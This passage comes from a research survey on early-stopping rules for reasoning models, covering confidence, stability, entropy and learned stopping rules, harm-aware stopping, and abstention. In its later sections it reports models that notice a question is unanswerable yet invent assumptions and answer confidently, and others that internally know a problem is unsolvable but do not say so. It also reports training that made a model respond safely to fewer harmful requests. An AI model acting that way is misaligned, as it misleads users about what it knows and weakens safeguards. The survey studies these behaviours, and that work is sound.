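| 1,000 | 53 | 97% |

A rule that stops at 90% confidence ends the reasoning after 800 tokens, with the right answer, 53. If each trial answer takes 10 tokens, the four trial answers add 40 tokens, and the rule saves 44% of the tokens overall. An 80% threshold would end the reasoning after 400 tokens, with the wrong answer, 47. Requiring the same answer twice in a row would also produce 47, while requiring it three times in a row would produce 53 after 1,000 tokens.

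### What the simple signals measure

Some rules use the model's confidence in a trial answer to estimate whether that answer is right. DEER, for example, stops the reasoning when the average probability of the answer's tokens is high enough. The estimate is unreliable when the model is poorly calibrated, because the model can then assign high probability to a wrong answer. In *ThinkBrake*'s tests on Qwen3-4B-Thinking, DEER cut thinking tokens by 22% on average, but accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 77.1% to 63.3%.

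Trial answers take few tokens if a program cuts them off at the first line break. Dong, Qin and Shah (2026), in *When Does Learning to Stop Help?*, measured averages of 4 to 11 tokens with the cut-off and up to 43 without it, because some models went on to explain their answers. The wording of the prompt for the trial answer also affects measured accuracy. On grade-school problems, Qwen3-32B's measured accuracy was 23% when the prompt was "the answer is" and 93% with a better prompt.

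A rule can use the stability of the trial answer to estimate whether more reasoning would change it. Dynasor prompts the model for an answer at regular intervals and stops the reasoning after eight in a row agree. Stability is closer than confidence to the value of computation, because a step that cannot change the answer is not worth running. But stability measures only whether the answer has changed recently. A model halfway through a long calculation may give the same bad guess at every checkpoint until it finishes. On AIME 2025, Dynasor lowered the accuracy of Qwen3-4B-Thinking from 76.2% to 53.3%.

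*EAT* avoids writing out an answer. Its signal is the model's uncertainty about the single token that would follow an end-of-thinking token. The entropy of the model's probabilities for that token,

H = −Σ p × ln p

is 0 if the model is certain of that token and 0.69 if it is split evenly between two. The rule keeps a running average M of the readings and a running variance V, and updates them after each paragraph:

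M ← (1 − α) × M + α × H

V ← (1 − α) × V + α × (H − M)²

With α at about 0.2, V mostly reflects the last five readings. The rule ends the reasoning when V falls below a threshold, which means the entropy has levelled off, whether high or low. Each reading takes about as much computation as one extra token. On MATH-500 and AIME 2025, the rule saved 12% to 22% of tokens without reducing accuracy.

Because the rule looks for a plateau in entropy, it can also stop a model that is still uncertain but is no longer making progress. But entropy can level off before a breakthrough as well as after one. The token after the end-of-thinking token is also often not part of the answer, and *EAT* reports measurements in which this token's entropy tracks accuracy but does not prove that it should.

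The rule in *ThinkBrake*, which compares the end-of-thinking token with the likeliest alternative, requires no trial answer at all, because the model has already calculated both probabilities. At the end of each sentence, it stops the reasoning if

ln(p(continue) ÷ p(end)) ≤ τ

For the Qwen3 models, τ was 0.1, so the rule stops the reasoning when the end-of-thinking token is at least 90% as likely as the best alternative. For Phi-4-Reasoning, τ was 2.5, so the token only has to be about one-twelfth as likely. The rule is equivalent to multiplying the end-of-thinking token's probability by e^τ at the end of each sentence and then choosing the most likely token.

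Using the ratio of the two probabilities, rather than their difference, matters when the model spreads its probability over many tokens. The likeliest token might then have a probability of 2% and the end-of-thinking token 0.1%. The difference is only 1.9 percentage points, but the model is 20 times as likely to write the likeliest token. A version of the rule that used the difference lowered accuracy on GPQA from 64.1% to 47.0%.

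Across six open-weight models, the ratio rule cut thinking tokens by 8% to 30% on mathematics and science questions. Average accuracy changed by less than half a point for four models and fell by 1.7 and 4.0 points for the other two. The worst losses were on hard problems, such as those in AIME 2025, where Qwen3-4B-Thinking fell from 76.2% to 62.8%. The rule measures how close the model is to stopping by itself, so its performance is limited by how well the model learned when to stop in training.

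### "Probably right" and "not worth continuing"

According to the theory, a model should stop when more thinking would improve the answer too little to justify the extra tokens. A rule based on confidence estimates how good the answer already is, so it can lead to a different decision, as these invented cases show. As earlier, the cases treat 1,000 tokens as worth one percentage point of accuracy.

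| Situation | Chance of being right now | Chance after more reasoning | Price of the extra tokens | Best choice | Rule with a 90% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfinished calculation | 40% | 95% after 300 tokens | 0.3 points | Continue | Continues |
| Half-remembered fact | 40% | 41% after 5,000 tokens | 5 points | Stop | Continues |
| Unchecked sum | 92% | 99% after 100 tokens | 0.1 points | Continue | Stops |
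| Checked sum | 99% | 99% after 100 tokens | 0.1 points | Stop | Stops |

The rule makes the wrong choice about the fact and the unchecked sum, and moving the threshold cannot fix both, because any threshold high enough to continue at 92% also continues at 40%. No threshold can separate the calculation from the fact either, because the chance of being right is the same in both. A stability rule correctly stops on the fact, where the model keeps repeating its guess, but it may also stop in the middle of the calculation.

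Ehab, El Gadarri and colleagues (2026), in *OS-Pruner*, prove that the loss from using a confidence threshold can be arbitrarily large, even if the confidence is exactly right. Their proof uses a model that is equally likely to be in either of two states. In both, its current answer has the same small chance ε of being right. In the good state, one more token makes the answer correct. In the bad state, M more tokens end in a wrong answer. If each token costs λ, the best rule continues in the good state and stops in the bad one, and earns

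½ × (1 − λ) + ½ × ε

A confidence threshold has to treat the two states alike. It earns ε if it stops in both and (1 − λ − λM)/2 if it continues in both, which is less than ε when M is large. With ε = 0.01, λ = 0.001 and M = 1,000, the best rule earns about 0.50 and the best threshold earns 0.01. The theorem concerns the worst case, so it doesn't show how much real models lose this way.

### Training a rule to stop

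A developer can train a small program to decide when to stop, instead of choosing one signal by hand. What it learns depends on which stopping points count as good in the training data.

LearnStop, the rule that Dong and colleagues developed, combines the simple signals. At each checkpoint it computes eight numbers:

- the tokens used so far and the number of the checkpoint
- the model's confidence in the trial answer and the entropy of its tokens
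- whether the answer matches the previous one, how many times in a row it has appeared, and its share of all trial answers so far
- how often the reasoning contains words such as "wait"

A logistic regression then turns a weighted sum of these numbers into an estimated probability that the trial answer is right. LearnStop ends the reasoning at the first checkpoint where this estimate passes a threshold. It needs the model's text and token probabilities but not its internal state. In this form, LearnStop gives a better estimate of whether the answer is probably right, and the objection to confidence thresholds still applies.

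Nagle, Saydaliev and colleagues (2026), in *TERMINATOR*, trained a rule to detect the point where the model first works out the answer it will eventually give. They had a larger model read tens of thousands of finished reasoning chains and mark that point. They labeled every token before it 0 and the rest 1. They trained one extra network layer, copied from the reasoning model's last layer, to predict the label from the model's internal state at each token. The rule ends the reasoning when most of the last 10 predictions are 1.

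TERMINATOR shortened reasoning by 14% to 55% on average, depending on the questions. With Qwen3-8B, the average response time on MATH-500 fell from 32.7 to 14.1 seconds, even though the extra layer slowed generation by 11%. It shortened reasoning less on unfamiliar material. A version trained only on programming improved accuracy on GPQA but still used 96% of the tokens.

*TERMINATOR* uses a target that is closer to the theory than correctness is. A model that is stuck on a wrong answer should stop, and these labels train the rule to stop it. But the labels are assigned in hindsight from a single chain, and they ignore the compute that tokens take. A chain that needs 20,000 more tokens to reach its final answer is labeled 0 until it gets there, even if those tokens are not worth generating.

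### Stopping as a sequence of choices

OS-Pruner is the closest of these rules to the full value of computation. Ehab and colleagues define the reward for stopping after paragraph i as

reward(i) = A(i) − λ × L(i)

where A(i) is 1 if the trial answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, L(i) is the number of tokens so far, and λ is the price per token. From any point in the reasoning, the best achievable value V satisfies

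V(i) = the larger of A(i) and E[V(i+1)] − λ × (tokens in paragraph i+1)

Here A(i) is the chance that the answer is right, given the reasoning so far, and V leaves out the tokens already generated. The first term is the value of stopping now. The second is the expected value of writing another paragraph and then choosing well whether to stop or continue. The equation therefore accounts for a paragraph that helps only several steps later, which the myopic rule ignores.

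Nobody can calculate the second term directly for a language model, so Ehab and colleagues trained a rule to maximize the reward on recorded chains. The chains covered about 40,000 mathematics problems, and they collected a trial answer after every paragraph. At the end of each paragraph, the rule takes the model's internal state as input and gives a probability of stopping.

Suppose a chain has three paragraphs of 500 tokens, the trial answers are wrong, right and right, and λ is 0.0001. The rewards for stopping are −0.05, 0.90 and 0.85. A rule that stops with probability 0.2 after the first paragraph, 0.5 after the second, and always after the third can expect

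0.2 × (−0.05) + 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.85 = 0.69

Training adjusts the probabilities to raise this number. In this example, it makes the rule less likely to stop after the first paragraph and more likely to stop after the second. The trial answers are already saved, so the model doesn't have to write new chains whenever the rule changes. With a low λ, training at first got stuck on a rule that almost never stopped, so Ehab and colleagues started with a high λ and lowered it in stages.

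With a 7-billion-parameter relative of DeepSeek-R1, OS-Pruner shortened the reasoning by 24% on average over three sets of mathematics problems, and accuracy fell from 71.4% to 71.1%. A rule of the same design, trained instead to predict correctness, shortened it by 11%, and accuracy fell to 70.8%. OS-Pruner cut 59% of the tokens on grade-school problems but only 7% on AIME.

The advantage was less clear with GPT-OSS-20B. OS-Pruner cut 11% of the tokens and lost 1.7 points of accuracy. A method that uses a second language model to check whether the reasoning is complete did about equally well. Ehab and colleagues chose each method's setting after seeing the results, so all these figures are somewhat optimistic. They also tested only mathematics and no model above 20 billion parameters.

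### When a learned rule beats a simple one

Dong and colleagues tested LearnStop on 18 combinations of task and model. They measured how much more accurate each rule was than a fixed token limit with the same average number of thinking tokens. The table shows LearnStop's advantage over the best single-signal rule, in percentage points, for the ten main combinations.

| Questions | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
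|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) | −1.7 | +2.8 |
| MATH-500 | +2.3 | +0.5 |
| MMLU-Pro (multiple choice, many subjects) | −1.3 | −1.3 |
| AIME | −2.4 | −1.0 |
| GPQA (science, multiple choice) | −1.0 | −0.2 |

Only the gains of 2.8 and 2.3 points are statistically distinguishable from zero. But the comparison slightly favours the simple rules, because it uses the best one for each row. The best rule varies between rows, and a developer would not know in advance which to use.

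The pattern has a plausible explanation. On GSM8K, models often reach the right answer early and then waver, so confidence, stability and the wording of the reasoning each add information. On multiple-choice questions, confidence in one of the listed options already provides most of the available information. On AIME, many chains never reach the right answer, so a rule trained to recognize right answers has little to detect.

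Trial answers use up part of the savings. At a cautious setting on GSM8K, LearnStop saved 54% of Qwen3-32B's thinking tokens, but only 33% after counting the trial answers. Accuracy fell from 92.9% to 91.5%. If a provider charges for sending the whole chain again at every checkpoint, the savings can disappear.

In a later version of the study, with 15 combinations and four models, Dong and colleagues added a tougher comparison. They counted a question as lost if the early answer was wrong but full reasoning would have answered it correctly. They then set each rule so that, with 95% confidence, it would lose at most 5% of questions. For example, a rule that loses none of 59 test questions qualifies, because a rule with a true loss rate of 5% would lose none of them less than 5% of the time. Under this condition, a single token limit for all questions saved more reasoning than the single-signal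 rules in 13 of the 15 combinations. A signal that sometimes indicates confidence in a wrong answer can meet the condition only with a strict threshold, which stops few questions early.

LearnStop saved 10 to 17 percentage points more tokens than the limit on GSM8K and MATH-500 with Qwen3 models, but the limit saved 4 to 14 points more on MMLU-Pro. MMLU-Pro has more questions that models get wrong however long they think, and a limit cuts short all those long chains without losing any correct answers.

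This version of LearnStop was also trained on different labels, which marked a checkpoint as safe to stop at if the trial answer was right or if full reasoning would have been wrong anyway. LearnStop therefore estimated something closer to whether further reasoning was worthwhile than whether the answer was right. Compared with labels for correctness alone, the new labels raised savings by 4 to 10 points on the Qwen3 mathematics tasks but lowered them in three other combinations. With the correctness labels, LearnStop's average lead over the token limit on the Qwen3 mathematics tasks would have been about half as large.

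None of these guarantees holds when the questions change. A LearnStop rule set on GSM8K and then used on MATH-500 with Qwen3-8B lost 22% of the questions, though the permitted loss was 5%. A token limit transferred the same way lost 23%.

### Questions that have no answer

Some questions leave out information needed to answer them. A model is then unlikely to be right, and more reasoning won't change that, so a rule that stops the model only when it is confident will let it keep thinking until it reaches its limit. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026) designed rules for this case in *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models*. When a rule stops the reasoning, the model can say that it doesn't know or ask the user for the missing details.

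One rule tracks how often the reasoning contains phrases such as "impossible to determine". Its list of 102 phrases came from comparing how models reasoned about ordinary word problems and about copies with a necessary fact removed. Models sometimes write these phrases on answerable questions too, so a developer first measures how often they normally appear, using reasoning collected from answerable questions. The developer doesn't need to predict how users will ask unanswerable ones.

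One of the rules treats the phrases as random arrivals, like buses. Let μ be the average gap between phrases on good questions, in tokens, and σ the standard deviation of the gaps. If N phrases have appeared after t tokens, the rule computes

Z = (N − t/μ) ÷ √(t × σ²/μ³)

Z is the number of standard deviations by which the count exceeds its normal level. Suppose the gaps between phrases have a mean (μ) and a standard deviation (σ) of 200 tokens. After 2,000 tokens, the expected count is 10 phrases, with a standard deviation of 3.2, so 20 phrases give a Z of 3.2. The threshold that halts at most 5% of good questions over 10 checks is about 2.6, so the rule stops the model. The 5% is approximate because the formula assumes that the gaps are independent, which is not true of real text.

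The other rule, Maxwise, has an exact guarantee. At every checkpoint, it computes the phrase density, which is the number of phrases divided by the number of tokens, and it records each calibration chain's highest density. With n calibration chains and a permitted error rate α, the threshold is the k-th smallest of these peaks, where k is (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up. The rule halts a new chain as soon as its phrase density exceeds the threshold.

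Suppose there are 99 calibration chains and α is 5%, so k is 95. If the new question is also a good one from the same source, its peak is equally likely to have any rank among the 100. It exceeds the threshold only if it ranks 96th or higher, which has a probability of at most 5%. Because the calculation uses each chain's peak, this 5% limit applies to all the checkpoints together.

The guarantee applies only to halting good questions by mistake. It doesn't ensure that the rule catches bad ones or that the answers to good ones are right, and it assumes that new questions resemble the calibration questions. Xie and colleagues deliberately broke that assumption in their experiments on 12 models, and report the largest benefits in mathematics. The rule needs only the text of the reasoning, so it could work with a commercial model, provided the company shows the full reasoning.

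### Why early stopping leaves harmful overthinking in place

Stopping sooner should give a model less time to abandon a right answer. Caldarella and colleagues tested this with their stability rule by counting how often a model reached the right answer but ended with a wrong one.

| Rule | Average steps | Accuracy | Right answer reached, then lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No early stopping | 17.2 | 66.5% | 10.1% |
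| Same answer for 5 steps | 8.9 | 64.3% | 18.4% |
| Same answer for 2 steps | 5.1 | 63.2% | 14.1% |

The share of lost answers went up with the rule. A stability rule stops the reasoning when an answer persists, and wrong answers can persist too. Suppose a model is counting bricks in a picture and its successive answers are 6, 5, 5, 6, 6 and 6, where 6 is right. Without a rule, the model recovers from its mistake, but a rule that stops at the first repeated answer ends the reasoning at 5. The same rule would prevent the mistake if the answers went 6, 6, 5, 5, but in this experiment the rule did more harm than good. The two-step rule had a lower loss rate than the five-step rule, probably because chains that stop very early have less chance to reach a right answer that they could then lose.

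TERMINATOR cannot prevent harmful overthinking even if it works perfectly, because it is trained to stop when the model reaches the answer it will finally give. In the earlier example with brackets, where the model found the correct answer, 4, and then changed it to 14, the training labels would mark the stopping point where the model reaches 14. Rules that predict correctness have the right target, but a model that abandons a correct answer may be just as confident in the wrong one.

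In practice, stopping rules have achieved little of the gain possible with hindsight. For example, the rule in *ThinkBrake* raised Qwen3-14B's accuracy on AIME 2024 from 71.7% to 77.9% but lowered it on AIME 2025 from 69.2% to 65.8%.

### Does the model already know when to stop?

A better rule might use information the model already has. Huang and colleagues argue that reasoning models contain implicit information about when to stop, but that ordinary sampling hides it by picking one token at a time without considering how good the whole chain is. Their search develops several chains in parallel and keeps those with the highest average log-probability per token. With four chains, it considers 32 continuations at every token and keeps the best four.

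On 100 problems from MATH-500, a 7-billion-parameter model got 84% right with ordinary sampling, using 3,126 thinking tokens on average. With the search, it got 92% right and used 2,213. When the search scored chains only by their latest token, the model used 1,712 tokens, but accuracy fell to 79%. In the chains that scored well as a whole, the end-of-thinking token was usually the top candidate as soon as it appeared among the candidates.

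This shows that the model's probabilities can pick out short, accurate chains from a set of alternatives, but not that a model partway through a single chain can determine whether to continue. The search also returns the first chain to finish, which favours short ones, and considering so many continuations takes far more computation than the shorter chain saves. Huang and colleagues reduced this computation by extending chains a whole step at a time and by training models on the chains they found. Their experiments used small models and mathematics problems.

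In Qwen3-1.7B, a few layers near the end of the network produce most of the score that triggers the end-of-thinking token, and the second-to-last of its 28 layers contributes about 40% of it. These layers form a "termination circuit" that seems to detect whether the model has just written an answer that matches one it has already worked out. Inserting the model's own correct final-answer sentence partway through the reasoning, after the answer had settled, made the end-of-thinking token the most likely next token in 94% of cases. The figure was 8% when the sentence contained a different number, and 16% when the correct sentence was inserted before the answer had settled.

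If the model stops when its written answer matches an internal one, it overthinks because nothing makes it write its answer down early. But this check doesn't measure how much further thinking would help, and the internal answer may be wrong. The signal is also hard to use, because pushing the model's internal state in any single direction reproduced at most a fifth of the effect. This is an informal analysis of one very small model, although the same pattern appeared in Qwen3-8B and in a model with 24 billion parameters.

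Other evidence suggests that a single chain contains only part of the information a rule needs. Nagle and colleagues found a sharp change in the model's token probabilities where the final answer first appears, but the change was clear only when they averaged thousands of chains. Dong and colleagues trained a simple classifier on Qwen3-8B's internal state to recognize safe stopping points. Given one safe point and one unsafe point, it scored the safe one higher about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On MATH-500, the classifier saved 14% of the tokens, while LearnStop saved 25%. OS-Pruner's results suggest that a rule with more capacity can extract more information from the same internal state.

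### Choosing what to do next

An agent that works on a long task has more options than stopping or thinking for longer. It can check a doubtful step, start again with a different approach, or combine two partial results. Dahal, Bakhtin and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Before Thinking*, describe an agent that makes this choice a separate job. The work, from Meta, dates from the end of September. One language model acts as controller and assigns tasks to others, called workers. The controller repeats a cycle:

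1. Assess: update a short summary of what the work has established so far.
2. Propose: list possible next tasks, without being told the remaining budget.
3. Evaluate: decide which proposal is worth its cost, given the budget that remains.
4. Dispatch: write instructions for the workers and choose which earlier results they see, or stop and submit one of those results.

Suppose a mathematical proof looks sound except for one unproved step. The controller might propose checking that step, having a second worker review the whole argument, or looking for another proof. It might then choose the check because the rest of the proof depends on that step.

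Dahal and colleagues compared this agent with a simpler one that had the same workers and the same number of model calls but chose each action in a single step. The agent with the separate controller did better in all 12 comparisons, across four benchmarks and three models, with average gains of about 4 points. On ProgramBench, where agents have to reconstruct a program, it scored 71.5% with GPT-5.5, against 63.7% for the simpler agent and 58.0% for OpenAI's own coding agent, Codex. With Claude Opus 4.8, it led Anthropic's Claude Code by only 1.7 points. The comparison with the simpler agent matched the number of calls but not necessarily the number of tokens, and it can't separate the effect of the four stages from that of the summary and the stored results.

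The Evaluate stage follows the theory by comparing what each possible task would add with how much of the budget it would use. But the controller makes this comparison by judgment, in response to a prompt, and nobody has calibrated its estimates. Each controller call also uses some of the budget available for the work, and on small budgets this overhead can leave the agent worse off than if it had acted without deliberating.

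Because this agent keeps earlier results, the controller can still submit a correct one if a later attempt goes wrong. A single chain of reasoning lacks this protection. But the controller must select the correct result, and Dahal and colleagues found that the agent improved less consistently at this than at producing a correct result.

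## Counting harm in the decision to stop

The budgets and stopping rules described so far aim for right answers with few tokens and don't account for harm. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models*, call an early stop clean if the answer is correct, the total computation is less than full reasoning would take, and the model doesn't go on reasoning inside its answer. Their comparison of 18 earlier studies has columns for mathematics, code and factual accuracy, among others, but none for harmful outputs. Dong and colleagues limit only the risk that stopping early will lose a correct answer.

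This hardly matters for a mathematics problem. But if a user asks how to make a poison, a rule tuned in this way would count a correct and complete answer as a success. A developer who checks only accuracy can also make a model less safe without noticing. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (*Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?*, 2026) found that one method of training for shorter reasoning lowered Qwen3-8B's rate of safe responses to harmful requests by about 10 points, although the model's accuracy on a multilingual test rose.

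### The missing term

The remedy is to subtract the expected harm:

net value = accuracy × value of a right answer − harm rate × size of the harm − token cost

For reasoning that stops after ℓ tokens, this is

N(ℓ) = v × A(ℓ) − H × h(ℓ) − c × ℓ

A(ℓ) is the accuracy, and h(ℓ) is the share of responses that are harmful. The weights v, for a right answer, and H, for a harmful response, put the two on the same scale, and c is the price per token. A wrong answer adds no value, and it counts as harmful only if it does damage, as bad medical advice can.

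At the best length, one more token adds as much as it takes away:

v × A′(ℓ) = c + H × h′(ℓ)

The last term reduces the value of each additional token if the harm rate rises with length, and increases it if the rate falls. A constant harm rate, however high, drops out of the equation and doesn't affect when the model should stop, though it may be a good reason not to release the model.

Let ℓ* be the best length when harm is ignored. If the harm rate rises throughout, no longer chain can beat ℓ*, because it was no better before and it also does more harm. The best stopping point can therefore only move earlier. If the rate falls throughout, the same argument rules out every shorter chain. For smooth curves and a small harm term,

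shift ≈ H × h′(ℓ*) ÷ (v × A″(ℓ*))

A″ is negative when returns diminish, so the stopping point moves earlier if the harm rate is rising and later if it is falling. When returns diminish slowly, A″ is close to zero, and even a slight trend in the harm rate can move the stopping point a long way.

In this invented example, a right answer is worth 1, a harmful response costs 10, and a thousand tokens cost 0.005.

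| Tokens | Accuracy | Net value ignoring harm | Rising harm rate | Net value | Falling harm rate | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.60 | 0.595 | 0.010 | 0.495 | 0.020 | 0.395 |
| 2,000 | 0.70 | 0.690 | 0.010 | 0.590 | 0.015 | 0.540 |
| 4,000 | 0.78 | 0.760 | 0.012 | 0.640 | 0.012 | 0.640 |
| 8,000 | 0.82 | 0.780 | 0.015 | 0.630 | 0.008 | 0.700 |
| 16,000 | 0.83 | 0.750 | 0.020 | 0.550 | 0.004 | 0.710 |

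If we ignore harm, the model should stop at 8,000 tokens. If the harm rate rises, it should stop at 4,000, because the next 4,000 tokens add 0.04 for accuracy but subtract 0.02 for tokens and 0.03 for harm. If the harm rate falls, it should go on to 16,000, because the last 8,000 tokens add 0.01 for accuracy and 0.04 for prevented harm, which together exceed the 0.04 subtracted for tokens. The stopping point moves once the weight on harm exceeds 6.7 in the rising case and 7.5 in the falling case.

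Changes this small are hard to measure. An experimenter would need about 23,000 independent responses at each length to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the harm rate from 1.2% to 1.5% at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting the rise in accuracy from 78% to 82% would take only about 1,600. The user may also be the wrong person to set the weight on harm, because the user pays for the tokens and gets the answer, but the harm may fall on someone else.

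### Refusing, asking and deferring

A model that stops reasoning can answer, refuse, ask the user for a missing detail, or defer to a person or a stronger model. If a right answer scores 1, a wrong one scores −L and refusing scores 0, the model should answer only if its chance of being right is above L ÷ (1 + L). *Is That Your Final Answer?* (Jurayj, Cheng and Van Durme, 2025) evaluates models with L set to 0, 1 and 20, which gives thresholds of 0%, 50% and about 95%.

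These alternatives also change the value of further thought. Suppose a right answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores −4, and the model is 70% sure of its answer. Answering now has an expected score of 0.7 − 0.3 × 4 = −0.5. A check that lowers the score by 0.02 would establish whether the answer is right, but wouldn't produce a better one.

| Alternative to answering | Value of the alternative | Best value without the check | Value with the check | Net gain from the check |
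|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | −0.50 | −0.52 | −0.02 |
| Refuse | 0 | 0 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Ask the user | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.33 |
| Defer to an expert | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.97 | −0.01 |

If the model has to answer, the check is useless, because the model would give the same answer whatever the check found. Being able to refuse makes the check very valuable. But if a good enough expert is available, the model should defer to the expert immediately. Hay and colleagues proved more generally that when a reasoner gains an extra option of known value, further computation is worthwhile only if that value lies within a certain range, which always includes the value of the best existing option. In this example the range runs from about −3.9 to 0.97.

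Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Quit*, treat quitting as an action that a model can take at any token. Their program estimates the chance that the finished answer will be right, and quits when this falls below the value of the fallback. If the estimates are exact, the rule never does worse on average than always finishing. On hard competition mathematics, a Qwen2.5 model got 43% of problems right. When it quit on 90% of them, it got 91% of the rest right, compared with 75% for the best alternative method. Davidov and colleagues also applied the rule to avoiding toxic text. To include harm explicitly, a model would quit when

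v × P(right) − H × P(harm) − cost of the remaining tokens < value of the fallback

With the weights used above, a 5% chance of harm cancels out a 50% chance of a right answer.

This rule can quit too early, for much the same reason that a myopic rule stops too early. Suppose the chance of success is 40% and the fallback is worth 0.5, so the rule quits. If the next paragraph of reasoning is equally likely to raise the chance to 80% or lower it to zero, waiting is worth ½ × 0.8 + ½ × 0.5 = 0.65 before token costs.

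The method in *Conformal Thinking* (Wang, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) also ends the reasoning when the model's confidence isn't rising fast enough. It counts wrong answers, missed solutions and wasted tokens as losses, but not harm.

Declining to act can also do harm, as it would if the intensive-care patient in Horvitz and colleagues' example needed the ventilator. Delay can also change which action is best. With the made-up numbers used earlier, ventilating was best if the probability of respiratory failure was above 1/5. If waiting for an expert cuts the ventilator's benefit from 4 units to 1, that threshold rises to 1/2.

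### Four comparisons that answer different questions

Researchers who report that reasoning makes a model safer, or less safe, may be comparing quite different things.

| Comparison | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Reasoning off against reasoning on | Should the model reason at all? |
| Short against long imposed budgets | What would change if the reasoning stopped here instead of there? |
| Naturally short against naturally long chains | Is a long chain a sign of trouble? |
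| The same model before and after reasoning training | What did the training change, including habits unrelated to length? |

Someone choosing a stopping rule needs to compare a model's answers under different imposed budgets, because the rule will cut off the reasoning of an already trained model. Dong and colleagues did this with an arithmetic problem about two people's ages, where the right answer is 109. They cut a single chain of reasoning from Qwen3-32B at seven points between 0 and 1,024 tokens, and the answers were 99, 99, 112, 119, 109, 109 and 109. A similar test for harm would cut the reasoning about a dangerous request at several points and record how often the resulting answers were harmful.

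The other comparisons can mislead. Comparing reasoning off with reasoning on shows only the total effect, so it would miss a case where reasoning reduces harm over the first 1,000 tokens and increases it over the next 10,000. Comparing chains of different natural lengths confuses the effect of length with the effect of the kind of request, just as it confuses length with difficulty on ordinary questions. If a model refuses blatantly harmful requests quickly and reasons at length about ambiguous ones, its long chains might end in harm more often even if every extra paragraph made harm less likely. A rule could still use length as a warning sign, but that wouldn't show that stopping sooner helps.

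Training changes the model itself. If a model refuses less often after reasoning training, cutting its reasoning short won't necessarily restore the refusals.

### Does reasoning help models abstain?

Abstention is a useful case because researchers have made several of these comparisons. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) used 20 sets of questions, many of which have no definite answer, for example because they omit a necessary fact. Two reasoning models abstained correctly 24% less often, on average, than the conventional models they were trained from. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) compared reasoning and conventional versions of models from six families. The reasoning versions were worse at abstaining, relative to how well they answered.

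The training reward is a likely cause. If a right answer earns 1 and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn 0, a guess with a 1% chance of being right earns more on average than abstaining. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) argues that rewards of this kind discourage models from declining to answer.

Results are less consistent when researchers set the reasoning length. When Kirichenko and colleagues raised the reasoning budget of the model s1.1 from 512 to 4,096 tokens, it answered more accurately, but its abstention stayed flat on one dataset and got worse on another. Results for o1 at different effort settings were mixed.

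*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (Zhao, Hooi and Ng, 2025) tested 14 models on factual questions they had to answer from memory. With more reasoning effort, gpt-oss-20b gave more false answers, and on one question set 95% of the additional false answers were to questions it had declined at lower effort. Grok-3 mini gave fewer false answers, mostly because it declined more often. Extra reasoning mainly made gpt-oss-20b more willing to answer and Grok-3 mini less willing.

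More recent models also gain little from higher effort alone. In *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) gave agents 200 bug reports about code that had already been fixed, so the right action was to change nothing. GPT-5.4 mini correctly made no changes in 61.5% of cases at low effort and 65.8% at extra-high effort, a difference within the margin of error. Telling it to reproduce the bug and then either fix it or abstain raised the rate from 60.5% to 88.5%, while telling it only to reproduce the bug before fixing it lowered the rate to 47.5%. But on code that was only partly fixed, the instruction that allowed abstention raised the share of cases in which the model wrongly did nothing from 77% to 94%.

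Extra reasoning can still help a system decide when to abstain. Jurayj and colleagues imposed budgets of 500 to 8,000 tokens on a smaller model related to DeepSeek-R1 and used a program to withhold its low-confidence answers. Longer reasoning raised the model's confidence in its right answers, which made them easier to separate from the wrong ones. The test used only 30 problems and did not account for the cost of tokens.

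Models also often detect on their own that a question has no answer. Tsvilodub and colleagues found that reasoning models identified the missing information within about the first quarter of the chain, then continued reasoning. *AbstentionOPSD* (2026) describes models that detect the gap, invent an assumption to fill it, and answer confidently. A two-sentence instruction allowing them to abstain markedly changes this behavior. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that models internally detect when a problem is unsolvable but don't state this in their answers.

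Training can connect noticing the gap with stopping. The reward that Tsvilodub and colleagues designed is

reward = 0.5 + 0.5 × (1 if the response is right, otherwise 0) − 0.5 × (share of the reasoning after the gap is first noticed)

A correct abstention counts as a right response. A model that identifies the gap in sentence 10 of its reasoning earns 0.92 if it abstains after 12 sentences and 0.63 if it abstains after 40. In four small models, this training improved abstention and shortened the reasoning by 44% on average. Accuracy on answerable questions fell by 3 points, compared with 9 points under a plain length penalty.

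In the example with the check, further thought was valuable because the model could refuse. That value disappears if the model answers anyway, so a developer who wants longer reasoning to help with doubtful requests first has to make sure the model treats refusing or asking as an acceptable result.

### Willingness and ability

A model does deliberate harm only if it is willing to try and able to succeed:

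harm rate = P(tries) × P(succeeds if it tries)

Longer reasoning can change both a model's willingness to attempt a harmful task and its ability to succeed. It gives the model time to notice that a request is dangerous or find an excuse for going along with it, and to work out the difficult steps. Suppose longer reasoning lowers the chance that a model tries from 10% to 6%, but raises its chance of success when it tries from 20% to 50%. The model refuses more often, yet the harm rate, which is the product of the two chances, rises from 2% to 3%. The harm rate rises whenever ability grows by a larger factor than willingness shrinks, and here ability grew by a factor of 2.5 while willingness shrank by a factor of about 1.7.

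A refusal rate measures only a model's willingness to do harmful tasks, while the rate at which it completes them also depends on its ability. Zeng and colleagues left most small models out of their results on AgentHarm, a test of harmful tasks for agents, because such models often score near zero simply through inability. If longer reasoning made one of these models more capable, it could complete more harmful tasks without becoming more willing to do them. Telling Qwen3-8B to be concise made it respond safely to fewer harmful requests on one test, but it also completed slightly fewer harmful tasks on AgentHarm. The choice of measure can therefore decide whether shorter reasoning looks safer. These results don't prove that willingness and ability moved in opposite directions, because the two tests contain different requests.

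The size of the harm can change as well. A model that reasons longer may give more complete instructions or choose a more damaging action, so H in the formula may grow with the length of the reasoning. An experiment that records only whether each response was harmful would miss this.

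## Harmful requests and adversarial prompts

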